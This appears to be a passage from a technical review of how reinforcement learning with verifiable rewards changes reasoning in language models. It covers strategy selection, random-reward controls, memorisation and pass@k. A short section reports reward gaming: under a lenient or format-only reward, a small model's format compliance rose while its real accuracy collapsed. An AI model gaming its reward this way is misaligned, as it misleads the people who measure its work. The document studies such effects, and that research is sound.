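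Without any penalty, a model that can only choose the strategy should end up using A every time. A model that can pick out correct traces has no single best outcome, because using only A, using only B and reciting one memorised solution all score 1. Where training ends therefore depends on the route it takes.

Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, because they can't represent every distribution over traces. Dymetman gives an example small enough to compute exactly. There are 27 possible sequences of three symbols, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model's choice of last symbol can depend only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the original mix of nine correct sequences. At $\beta = 0.2$ it puts 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97 percent on one of them. A model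 with limited flexibility therefore gets the highest score by abandoning most of the correct answers, even though a weak penalty was supposed to preserve their variety.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for strategies with fixed rewards. If the gap between the best and second-best strategy is large enough relative to $\beta$, nearly all the probability goes to the best one despite the penalty. In their experiments, five versions of this kind of training eventually led to a sudden drop in accuracy in both Qwen and Phi models, which they attribute to the loss of alternative strategies. Training that exposed the models to several methods and kept those methods in balance avoided the drop.

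### Do models mainly choose better strategies?

Measuring the success rate of each strategy before and after training can distinguish the two cases. If the model only learns to choose between strategies, it changes how often it uses each one, but their success rates stay the same. If it learns to pick out correct traces within a strategy, that strategy's success rate rises.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025) made this comparison in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a small Qwen model had to reach a target by adding and subtracting given numbers, such as making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. Another language model sorted the Qwen model's attempts into patterns, such as starting with the largest numbers and adjusting with the smaller ones. The researchers compared 64 attempts at each of 256 problems before and after 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning.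 To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave the Qwen model from before and after training the opening of an attempt that followed the pattern and let it finish.

Before training, the model relied mainly on three patterns. Afterwards, it relied mostly on the most accurate one and used one of the less accurate ones much less often, while each pattern's success rate hardly changed. Training also increased the share of accurate patterns in long arithmetic and in several kinds of competition problem. The paper's final version, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), describes the success rates as relatively stable and adds that training mostly acts on a small set of critical tokens.

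These results suggest that RL mainly changes which strategy the model chooses, at least in the tasks they cover. The earlier version of the paper makes a weaker claim about the success rates, that they "sometimes" remain nearly unchanged. Because the base model wrote the openings, the test would miss any improvement in how the RL model carries out the early part of a pattern. The list of patterns also came from the base model's attempts, so a new pattern would have had no category of its own. For QwQ-32B, the largest model in the study, the researchers could measure only the shares.

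Their theory assumes that each pattern's success rate is fixed. It gives the 0.83 in the example above and also predicts when training will be slow. Suppose the model uses A for only 5 percent of attempts, B for 50 percent, and a third strategy, C, with a success rate of 50 percent, for the remaining 45 percent. The overall success rate is 40.5 percent. The gradient is 0.010 on A's logit and 0.043 on C's, so C's logit at first grows more than four times as fast, although A succeeds more often. C's logit starts to fall only when the overall success rate passes 50 percent.

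Chen and colleagues call this an entanglement stage, and they estimate that its length increases very steeply the rarer the best pattern is at the start. In long arithmetic, the model either converged quickly or had trouble converging for a long time, depending on how they had fine-tuned it beforehand. A step that becomes more common halfway through training may therefore belong to a second-best strategy that later declines.

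### Giving steps different amounts of credit

Credit assignment means deciding how much each part of an attempt contributed to its score. GRPO gives every token in an attempt equal credit, which takes little computation and doesn't require judging individual steps in the trace. Several groups tried alternatives in 2026, and their results give some idea of which unhelpful steps equal credit strengthens.

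Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, asked a language model to mark which earlier steps each step in a trace depends on. They passed credit backwards from the answer along these links and gave none for repetition. They then adjusted each step's credit according to whether it raised the model's probability of the correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher on four mathematics benchmarks than one trained with ordinary GRPO, which gives every step equal credit. It also wrote 8 to 31 percent fewer tokens, mostly because it performed fewer operations and reached fewer dead ends. The GRPO-trained model was evidently writing many tokens it didn't need. Some of this excess may have been there before training, so the comparison is better evidence that equal credit leaves unnecessary steps in place than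 that it creates them.

Identifying which tokens deserve credit is surprisingly hard to do with little compute. One idea is to tell the model that its finished solution was right and see which tokens become more probable. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested this on 400 traces, telling the model once that the solution was brilliant and correct and once that it was terrible and wrong. If the signal reflected each token's contribution, the two messages should have pushed its probability in opposite directions. But among tokens whose probabilities clearly changed after both messages, 91 to 96 percent moved in the same direction both times.

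The tokens that responded most to praise were words like "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and operators barely responded. He and colleagues then reduced the credit for the most responsive tokens. This outperformed GRPO on long mathematical problems with the same number of updates, though strong reductions made training unstable. The result suggests that too much of GRPO's update goes to connecting words, but a word that responds to praise may still affect what the model writes next.

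A step's effect can be measured more directly when the step has a clear beginning and end. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. The model gave one answer just before using the tool and another after considering the result. If both answers were correct, the tool call was redundant and received no credit for the final answer. Ordinary GRPO would have given the call its full share of the reward.

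Scoring steps with a learned model brings back the problem that led DeepSeek to avoid such models. Agrawal and colleagues found that when they used the combined step scores as the reward, the scores rose but the number of correct answers stayed flat. Their method therefore uses step scores only for groups in which every rollout fails. To predict which steps any of these schemes will strengthen, we replace the reward in the formulas with the credit the scheme assigns.

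### Weights and new prompts

We can work out from the shares and success rates which behaviours gain on the training problems, but not which weights will change, because many different weight changes could raise A's share by the same amount.

The formulas for the two strategies also treat each strategy as a unit with a logit of its own. A real model has no such logit, and an update on one trace changes the probability of others because they share weights. Write $U_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of trace $i$. As Huang and colleagues explain, a small update on trace $j$ changes the log-probability of trace $i$ by about

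$$\alpha\, A_j\, (U_i \cdot U_j)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the dot product measures how far the two gradients overlap. If they point in similar directions, rewarding one trace also makes the other more likely. Among correct solutions by a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, pairs that used the same method overlapped much more than pairs that used different methods, for which the overlap was weak or negative. This makes it reasonable to treat a strategy as a unit, at least roughly. But the overlaps depend on the particular network, and we can only find them by measuring.

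It is also unclear what carries over to new prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two personas. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical, and before reinforcement learning the model chose each persona about half the time. The researchers then trained it only on questions labelled A and rewarded only correct answers. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy, initially 40 percent under both labels, rose to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell to zero on those labelled B.

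The gradient correctly predicts that Alice will win on the training questions. The result on the B questions depends on what else Alice does, and the training rewards contain no information about that. The same pattern appeared when the two personas differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, instead of in their names. The researchers built these personas deliberately, and habits in ordinary models may rarely be tied together so tightly. Still, anyone who tested this model only on questions like those in its training would have seen only an improvement.

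## Checking that reward made the step more common

The two-strategy formula predicts which steps should become more common. To test this, we have to count the step in traces from both the base model and the RL model. To find out whether the reward caused a change, we also have to train another copy of the base model with a different reward.

### Counting steps

The easiest way to count a reasoning step is to search for a word that marks it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, counted a solution as "code reasoning" if it contained the string "python". This suits the model they studied, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes Python programs in the middle of its working. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program and the program's output to fifteen decimal places, although it had no way to run code. Few other steps can be identified so reliably by a single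 word.

For other steps, researchers often ask a second language model to classify the text. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to identify four behaviours: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach, setting a subgoal and working backwards from the target. The models were playing Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Late in training, a small Qwen model stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. A classifier that counts only explicit checks would record a decline in checking, though the model was arguably still checking every attempt.

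Classifier errors can also produce an apparent change in how often the model checks its work. Suppose a classifier detects 60 percent of terse checks and 90 percent of wordy ones. If the model makes 100 terse checks before training and 100 wordy ones after, the count rises from 60 to 90 even though the number of checks stayed the same. Researchers should therefore compare the classifier's labels with human labels on traces from both the base model and the trained model.

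The third method compares the probabilities that the two models give the same text. A researcher takes a fixed set of traces, stops each one at the end of a line and measures how likely each model is to continue with "Wait" or with a particular checking sentence. Both models get the same text, so trace length can't distort the result, and the method picks up changes too small to show in a few hundred samples. But a check can begin in many ways, and a rise for one wording may only reflect a change of phrasing. The result also depends on which model wrote the traces. If the RL model sets up its equations more carefully, it may rarely reach the kind of confused working that used to lead the base model to write "Wait".

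### What to hold fixed

Researchers should count steps per token as well as per trace, and give both models the same token limit. A model that tends to hit the limit before reaching a final answer will seem not to check its answers.

Changing the prompt can affect a model's score as much as training does. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by Shao's group, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard markers around a user's question, sharply lowered the base model's score. They conclude that much of this model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning was adaptation to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a gain in "reasoning abilities"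 should at least exceed what a better prompt achieves without training.

The method of extracting answers can reverse a result. A small experiment on the forum LessWrong, *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, compared three methods on a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model's solutions to grade-school problems. A lenient rule, which accepted any solution containing the correct number, caught nearly all the correct solutions, but 30 percent of the solutions it accepted were wrong. A strict rule, which counted only a number inside the requested tags, missed 69 percent of the correct solutions. Taking the last number in the text worked best, with 4 percent false passes and 9 percent misses.

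The author then trained the model with the lenient rule as its reward. Accuracy by the last-number rule rose from 26 to 34 percent, while the share of solutions with the requested tags fell from 39 to 6 percent. Scored with the strict rule, the same run would have looked like a collapse in accuracy.

### Breaking the link between answer and reward

Random rewards serve the same purpose for a model as unpaired lights and meals do for the second dog, but the parallel isn't exact. A coin flip gives about half the rollouts a score of 1 on every problem, including problems the model never solves. Those problems produce no update with a real checker, so the coin-flip model trains on text that the other model wouldn't train on. Shuffling the checker's real scores among the rollouts in each group would be a closer match, because it keeps the number of rewards per problem and breaks only their link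 to the answer.

Format-only rewards and wrong-answer rewards preserve part of the link. To score under either, a rollout has to reach the end and present an answer in the expected form. Shao and colleagues point out that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so a wrong-answer reward still favours largely correct working. For the wrong-answer run, they also kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the problems changed along with the reward.

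Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO and five kinds of reward. Before training, it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500 and used code in 65 percent of its solutions.

| Reward | A rollout scores 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points | Solutions with code after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the true answer | 29.1 | 47% |
| Majority vote | it matches the base model's most common answer | 27.1 | 72% |
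| Wrong answer | it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 | 86% |
| Random | a coin flip says so | 21.4 | 82% |
| Format only | it contains a boxed answer | 13.8 | 93% |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This result drew the most attention because many papers had used similar gains in Qwen models as evidence for new training methods.

The last column matters more for a claim about steps. With correct rewards, code reasoning rose sharply early in training, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in prose. By training step 150, it was less common than at the start. With random rewards, it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6 percent. A researcher who ran only the correct rewards and stopped early would have concluded that rewarding correct answers teaches this model to reason in code.

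The code seems to account for part of the gain in accuracy. Before training, solutions with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and solutions without code were right 28.0 percent of the time. Averaged over the rewards, 58 percent of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code. When Shao and colleagues forced each solution to begin "Let's solve this using Python" instead of training the model, the score rose by 15 points.

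On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers added about 10 points, and rewards for correct answers added 15. On the 2025 competition, which postdates the training data of all the models, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the effect of the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

### Why other models did not follow

The team repeated the training on eight more models. Random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Among the models whose solutions the team examined, OLMo2-7B and the Llama models never wrote code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98 percent of its solutions, but only 21 percent of those were right, compared with 40 percent of its solutions without code, so more code would not have helped it. Forcing Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to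 begin with Python cut its score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote a lot of code and did worse with it than without. Training it with rewards for correct, majority-vote or wrong answers made code less common, and nearly all its improvement came from problems where it switched to prose. The same rewards can therefore make a step more common in one model and less common in another.

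Format-only rewards vary just as much. They added 13.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but in the LessWrong experiment accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025 over 100 steps, while the share of solutions in the requested format rose from 0.438 to 1.000. Both improved when the reward gave 70 percent of its weight to accuracy and 30 percent to format. This was a single run on 100 training problems. The author also seems to have tested the last-number rule only on solutions from the untrained model, so some of the fall could come from a change in how the trained model ends its solutions, though that is unlikely to explain all of a drop of nearly 90 percent.

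### Where the gain from random rewards comes from

With random scores, a token gets a positive advantage as often as a negative one, so the updates to its probability should cancel out. Shao and colleagues suggested that GRPO's clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has risen 20 percent above its value at sampling time, a typical limit, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but still allows updates that lower it. Random scores then lower the probability on average. The reverse happens once a token's probability has fallen by 20 percent.

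Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that starts at a probability of 85 percent. Its ceiling would be 102 percent, which is impossible, so only its floor of 68 percent has an effect. Clipping therefore limits how far likely tokens can fall but not how far they can rise, and this strengthens habits that are already common in the model, such as writing code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

When Shao's team switched clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain in 650 training steps. Results varied widely between random seeds, and a few runs improved by chance. The team left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, but presented clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

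Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it. The conflicting accuracy results are a stronger objection to the clipping explanation than this difference in size, because the ordinary part averages out to about zero over many random scores, while even a small bias from clipping adds up.

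Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent. On this account, random rewards made the model better at retrieving answers it had memorised.

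To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with five or ten steps, and trained Qwen on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. This is good evidence that the gains on MATH-500 don't carry over to unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains those gains, because long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in other ways. For example, reasoning in code may help less with arithmetic.

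*Exploration vs Exploitation* also disputes this explanation. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training broke down. But Chen and colleagues mention that its base model and its teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500, so this result can't rule out memorisation. They propose instead that strong models lose less when rewards go to the wrong rollouts. This could explain why random rewards don't ruin a strong model, but not why they would improve it, because random rewards give the correct rollouts a total advantage of zero on average.

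So the source of the gain is still in dispute. But in every proposed explanation, the rise in code under random rewards had nothing to do with correct answers, which is all the control needs to show.

### Changing the base model instead

If reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours the base model already has, changing the base model should change the outcome even when the reward stays the same. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown for 250 steps. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama about 30. Even before training, Qwen showed much more of all four behaviours, especially checking its work and abandoning failed approaches.

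The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviours, which they call priming, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Primed Llama did as well as Qwen. To test whether longer traces alone would help, they primed other copies with empty reasoning or with placeholder text of the same length, and these copies stayed at 30 to 35 percent. Priming with solutions that all reached wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones. Llama evidently needed examples of the behaviours before reinforcement learning could make use of them. That fits the two-strategy formula, in which the gradient for a strategy the model never uses is zero.

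Reinforcement learning didn't strengthen every behaviour the model started with. When Llama was primed with all four behaviours, checking and abandoning failed approaches became more common during training, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common. But setting subgoals and working backwards each persisted when the model was primed with only that behaviour and abandoning failed approaches. Whether a step persists therefore depends on what else the model could do. These experiments show that the starting behaviours affect what training achieves. They don't include random rewards, so they can't show that rewarding correct answers made checking more common.

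Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pre-trained their own small models so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. The data included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognisably different formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, nearly every model wrote in just one of these formats.

In one model with 150 million weights, 62 percent of solutions at first followed a code format called OpenMathInstruct1, and 28 percent followed a simpler one, TinyGSM. Within one pass through the training problems, the model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, its more accurate format. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pre-training data. The new model began with similar shares, and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but this time OpenMathInstruct1 took over and final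 accuracy was lower.

The two-strategy formula gets the second case wrong. One possible reason is that it needs success rates for each training problem, while the published rates are averages over test problems. Another is that the formats share weights, so rewarding one can also strengthen the other. In most of the runs, the most accurate format did become the most common. Which format that is can depend on the model's size. A model with a billion weights turned to ordinary language, although this had been its rarest format at the start.

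Training also made trivial details more uniform. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained only on TinyGSM opened its solutions with a comment in either single or double quotation marks. During reinforcement learning, one kind became the norm as accuracy rose, even though the choice can't affect the answer.

### Supervised training on the same problems

A model might pick up a step just from training on correct solutions, without any comparison between good and bad attempts. One way to test this is expert iteration. *Echo Chamber*, which also uses this method, samples 64 attempts at each problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the base model on them. The problems and the style of writing stay the same, but wrong attempts are discarded instead of being given negative advantages. If the step becomes more common by as much as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, the negative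 advantages weren't needed.

Fine-tuning on another model's traces is a looser comparison. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 solutions per problem from public models and grouped those with similar wording, so that each group counts as one path. These are the average numbers of paths per problem on AIME 2024 for models with 1.5 billion weights:

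| Model | Correct paths | Incorrect paths |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| After fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 |

The number of incorrect paths fell partly because a more accurate model has fewer wrong solutions to sort into groups. The drop in correct paths is more informative, because the RL model wrote more correct solutions, yet they fell into fewer groups. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, correct paths fell from 23.6 to 5.8 in a larger model.

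The researchers also sorted sentences by meaning into 2,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by how often each model used them. Usage fell about 2.5 times as steeply with rank after reinforcement learning, and about a third as steeply after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore concentrated the traces on fewer kinds of sentence. This measure doesn't require a list of steps in advance, but two sentences in the same cluster may serve different purposes in the reasoning.

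Different developers trained the models in this comparison on different problems. Fine-tuning also used solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, which may be enough to explain the new correct paths. The study therefore describes what the two kinds of training typically do, but doesn't show that reward alone caused the difference.

If models are fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, the test run and the control run need the same fine-tuning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, chess models that were fine-tuned on single best moves came out of reinforcement learning with reasoning that was inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models fine-tuned on sequences of moves played about as well, and their reasoning stayed consistent with their moves.

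### What a claim about reward should report

The quantity that matters is the difference between two trained models:

$$\text{effect of rewarding correctness} = f_{\text{correct}} - f_{\text{control}}$$

$f_{\text{correct}}$ is how often the step appears after training with correct rewards, and $f_{\text{control}}$ is how often it appears after equally long training with random or shuffled rewards. For code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 150 steps, $f_{\text{correct}} - f_{\text{control}}$ is 47 minus 82, or −35 percentage points. Subtracting the base model's 65 percent from $f_{\text{correct}}$ instead gives −18 points, but that figure combines the effect of rewarding correctness with the effects training has regardless of the answers.

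Both numbers need a spread over several runs, because random-reward training varies so much between seeds. A reader also needs the base model's figure, the rule for counting the step, that rule's error rate on each model's traces, the prompt, the sampling temperature, the token limit and the method for extracting answers. Measuring the frequency at several points in training would have shown that code reasoning rose early and fell later. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future work routinely include such controls and test more than one family of models.

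A sound claim might read: "In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 150 steps of GRPO with correct rewards lowered the share of MATH-500 solutions containing code from 65 to 47 percent, while random rewards raised it to 82 percent." It would still need the number of runs. The much broader claim that "reinforcement learning taught the model to reason in code" would have been false for this model when trained with correct rewards.

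## Checking whether the ability is new

Comparing models trained with different rewards shows what the reward changed, but not whether the base model could already do the same thing. Suppose the base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 200. On a benchmark that allows one attempt, it will almost always fail. If the RL model solves the problem reliably, the ability will look new. Researchers therefore give the base model many attempts and check whether any succeed.

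### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. For the model that succeeds once in 200 attempts, that chance is 0.5 percent with one attempt, 72 percent with 256 and 99 percent with 1,024.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and the result of a single batch of $k$ attempts depends heavily on luck. Researchers therefore sample a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

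$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts, two of them correct, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of these contain only wrong attempts. Pass@3 is therefore $64/120$, or 53 percent. This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the sampling is the true value. Putting the observed success rate of 20 percent into $1-(1-p)^3$ would give 49 percent, and that shortcut is too low on average.

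An RL model can score higher than its base model at pass@1 but lower at pass@k when k is larger. For example, on a test of ten problems, the base model might solve each problem in 5 percent of its attempts, while the RL model solves six of them in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5 percent and the RL model 54 percent. The base model is ahead from 18 attempts onwards, and with 100 attempts it scores 99 percent while the RL model scores 60 percent.

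### When the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross in this way in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared public RL models with the base models they were trained from, Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem at temperature 0.6. The RL models led at first, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

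The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO themselves. These are its scores on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, which lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 3 points of accuracy and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points. The base model didn't score higher on every benchmark, though. On MATH-500, the model trained for 150 steps reached 97.2 percent with 256 attempts, against 96.2 percent for the base model.

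Yue and colleagues argue that if a base model can, with enough attempts, solve every problem its RL version solves, then training has only made existing solutions more likely. On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those 20.

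The researchers tested whether the base model could already produce the RL model's solutions by measuring their perplexity under the base model, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For two AIME problems, the perplexity of the RL model's traces was about as low as that of the base model's own more predictable traces. This is weaker evidence than the lists of solved problems, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a trace. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 percent.

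Two of their other comparisons rule out simple explanations. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces stayed well above its base model throughout the range of $k$, so pass@k can show a gain at large $k$. RL models also write less varied text than their base models at the same temperature, but this does not fully explain the result. When the researchers raised an RL model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

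### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen and colleagues object that a right answer may come from wrong reasoning, and more attempts make a lucky guess more likely. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would score 0.1 percent on pass@1 and 64 percent on pass@1024. The base model's lead at large $k$ could therefore be partly luck.

Yue and colleagues checked whether right answers were lucky guesses by reading the traces behind them on the hardest problems, those that a model solved in less than 5 percent of attempts. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model had a sound trace for five of the remaining six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for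 four of six. Luck evidently doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results also support this, because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests.

But judging a trace is difficult. Yue and colleagues print a "correct response" from the base model to an AIME problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then works out $437 + 2 \times 234$ as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. A strict marker would reject this trace for its arithmetic, while a lenient one would accept it because the method is sound.

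Earlier in the same trace, the model checks its work when it gets a negative number of residents, writing that there must be an error and starting again. This model could therefore make such a check before any reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues picked the trace by hand from 2,048 samples, so it doesn't show how common these checks are.

### What large k can't show

A base model that fails in all of its attempts may still be able to solve the problem. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 90 percent chance of failing all of 1,024 attempts. More attempts would lower that chance, but they would also produce more lucky guesses.

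With unlimited attempts, pass@k reaches 100 percent for any model, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Even a program that typed tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. The base model could therefore have written any trace, so we learn nothing about the model from the fact that it could have written a particular one.

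Sampling settings can also make a solution impossible to sample. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability at each position. A solution that needs a token outside that set cannot appear, however large $k$ is, even though the same weights would occasionally produce it under a different setting.

"Training only reweights what the base model can already write" is a weak claim, because reweighting alone could turn a useless model into a nearly perfect one. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the ideal outcome of training multiplies the probability of each correct trace by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A success rate of one in a billion would become 99 percent. In practice, training couldn't achieve this, because it can't reinforce a solution that never appears in a rollout.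 It is more useful to ask whether the base model produces the solution often enough for training, or a patient user, to find it.

### Combining known skills

The training run in the table lasted only 450 steps, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would overtake the base model. Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that it can. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe explain in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) that, on this view, prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. The outcome also depends on the starting model. Qu reports in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) that the experiments in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* raised pass@k at large $k$ by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model still in pre-training, while fine-tuning the model first mostly narrowed its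 output.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that the benchmarks are at fault. If the base model already solves most problems within a few hundred attempts, it has little need to learn anything new in training. They therefore invented a task that the model couldn't have seen, using 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, for example, and another removes vowels. The functions have names such as "func_16" that don't reveal what they do.

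The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that nested two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on functions left out of that stage. Accuracy rose to about 30 percent on problems with three nested functions and about 15 percent with four. Training on single functions left both accuracies near zero, as did rejection fine-tuning, which, like expert iteration, trains a model on its own correct attempts. Even on two-function problems, rejection fine-tuning reached only 15 percent, compared with 64 percent for reinforcement learning.

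The gap in pass@k between the RL model and the base model depended on difficulty. With one or two functions, the base model caught up as $k$ grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With five, the RL model's lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Averaging over easy and hard problems could hide such a gain, an effect Yuan and colleagues call the "reranking illusion".

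The model's errors also changed. Before reinforcement learning, it ignored the nesting in more than half its attempts at three-function problems, often by applying a single function. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its mistakes came from misapplying an individual function. The earlier fine-tuning had used only single functions, so it may have trained the model to apply just one. If so, part of the gain could come from recovering an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. But the improvement carried over to Countdown, where accuracy with three numbers rose from 17 to 35 percent without any reinforcement learning on that game. Reversing an effect specific to the string task wouldn't obviously help there.

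In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed two of them together, which fits Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their findings. Its model had the individual skills, but reinforcement learning on combined problems achieved nothing unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some combined examples.

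Qu's experiments suggest an explanation. He taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and to add three to the first digit, with 10 wrapping around to 0. Doing both in that order turns 47192 into 71924 and then 01924. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, with 64 attempts at each problem. Qu then trained the models with GRPO, either directly or after fine-tuning them on 100 examples that combined the operations.

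| Model | Combined examples | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7% | 31% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63% | 98% | 99% |

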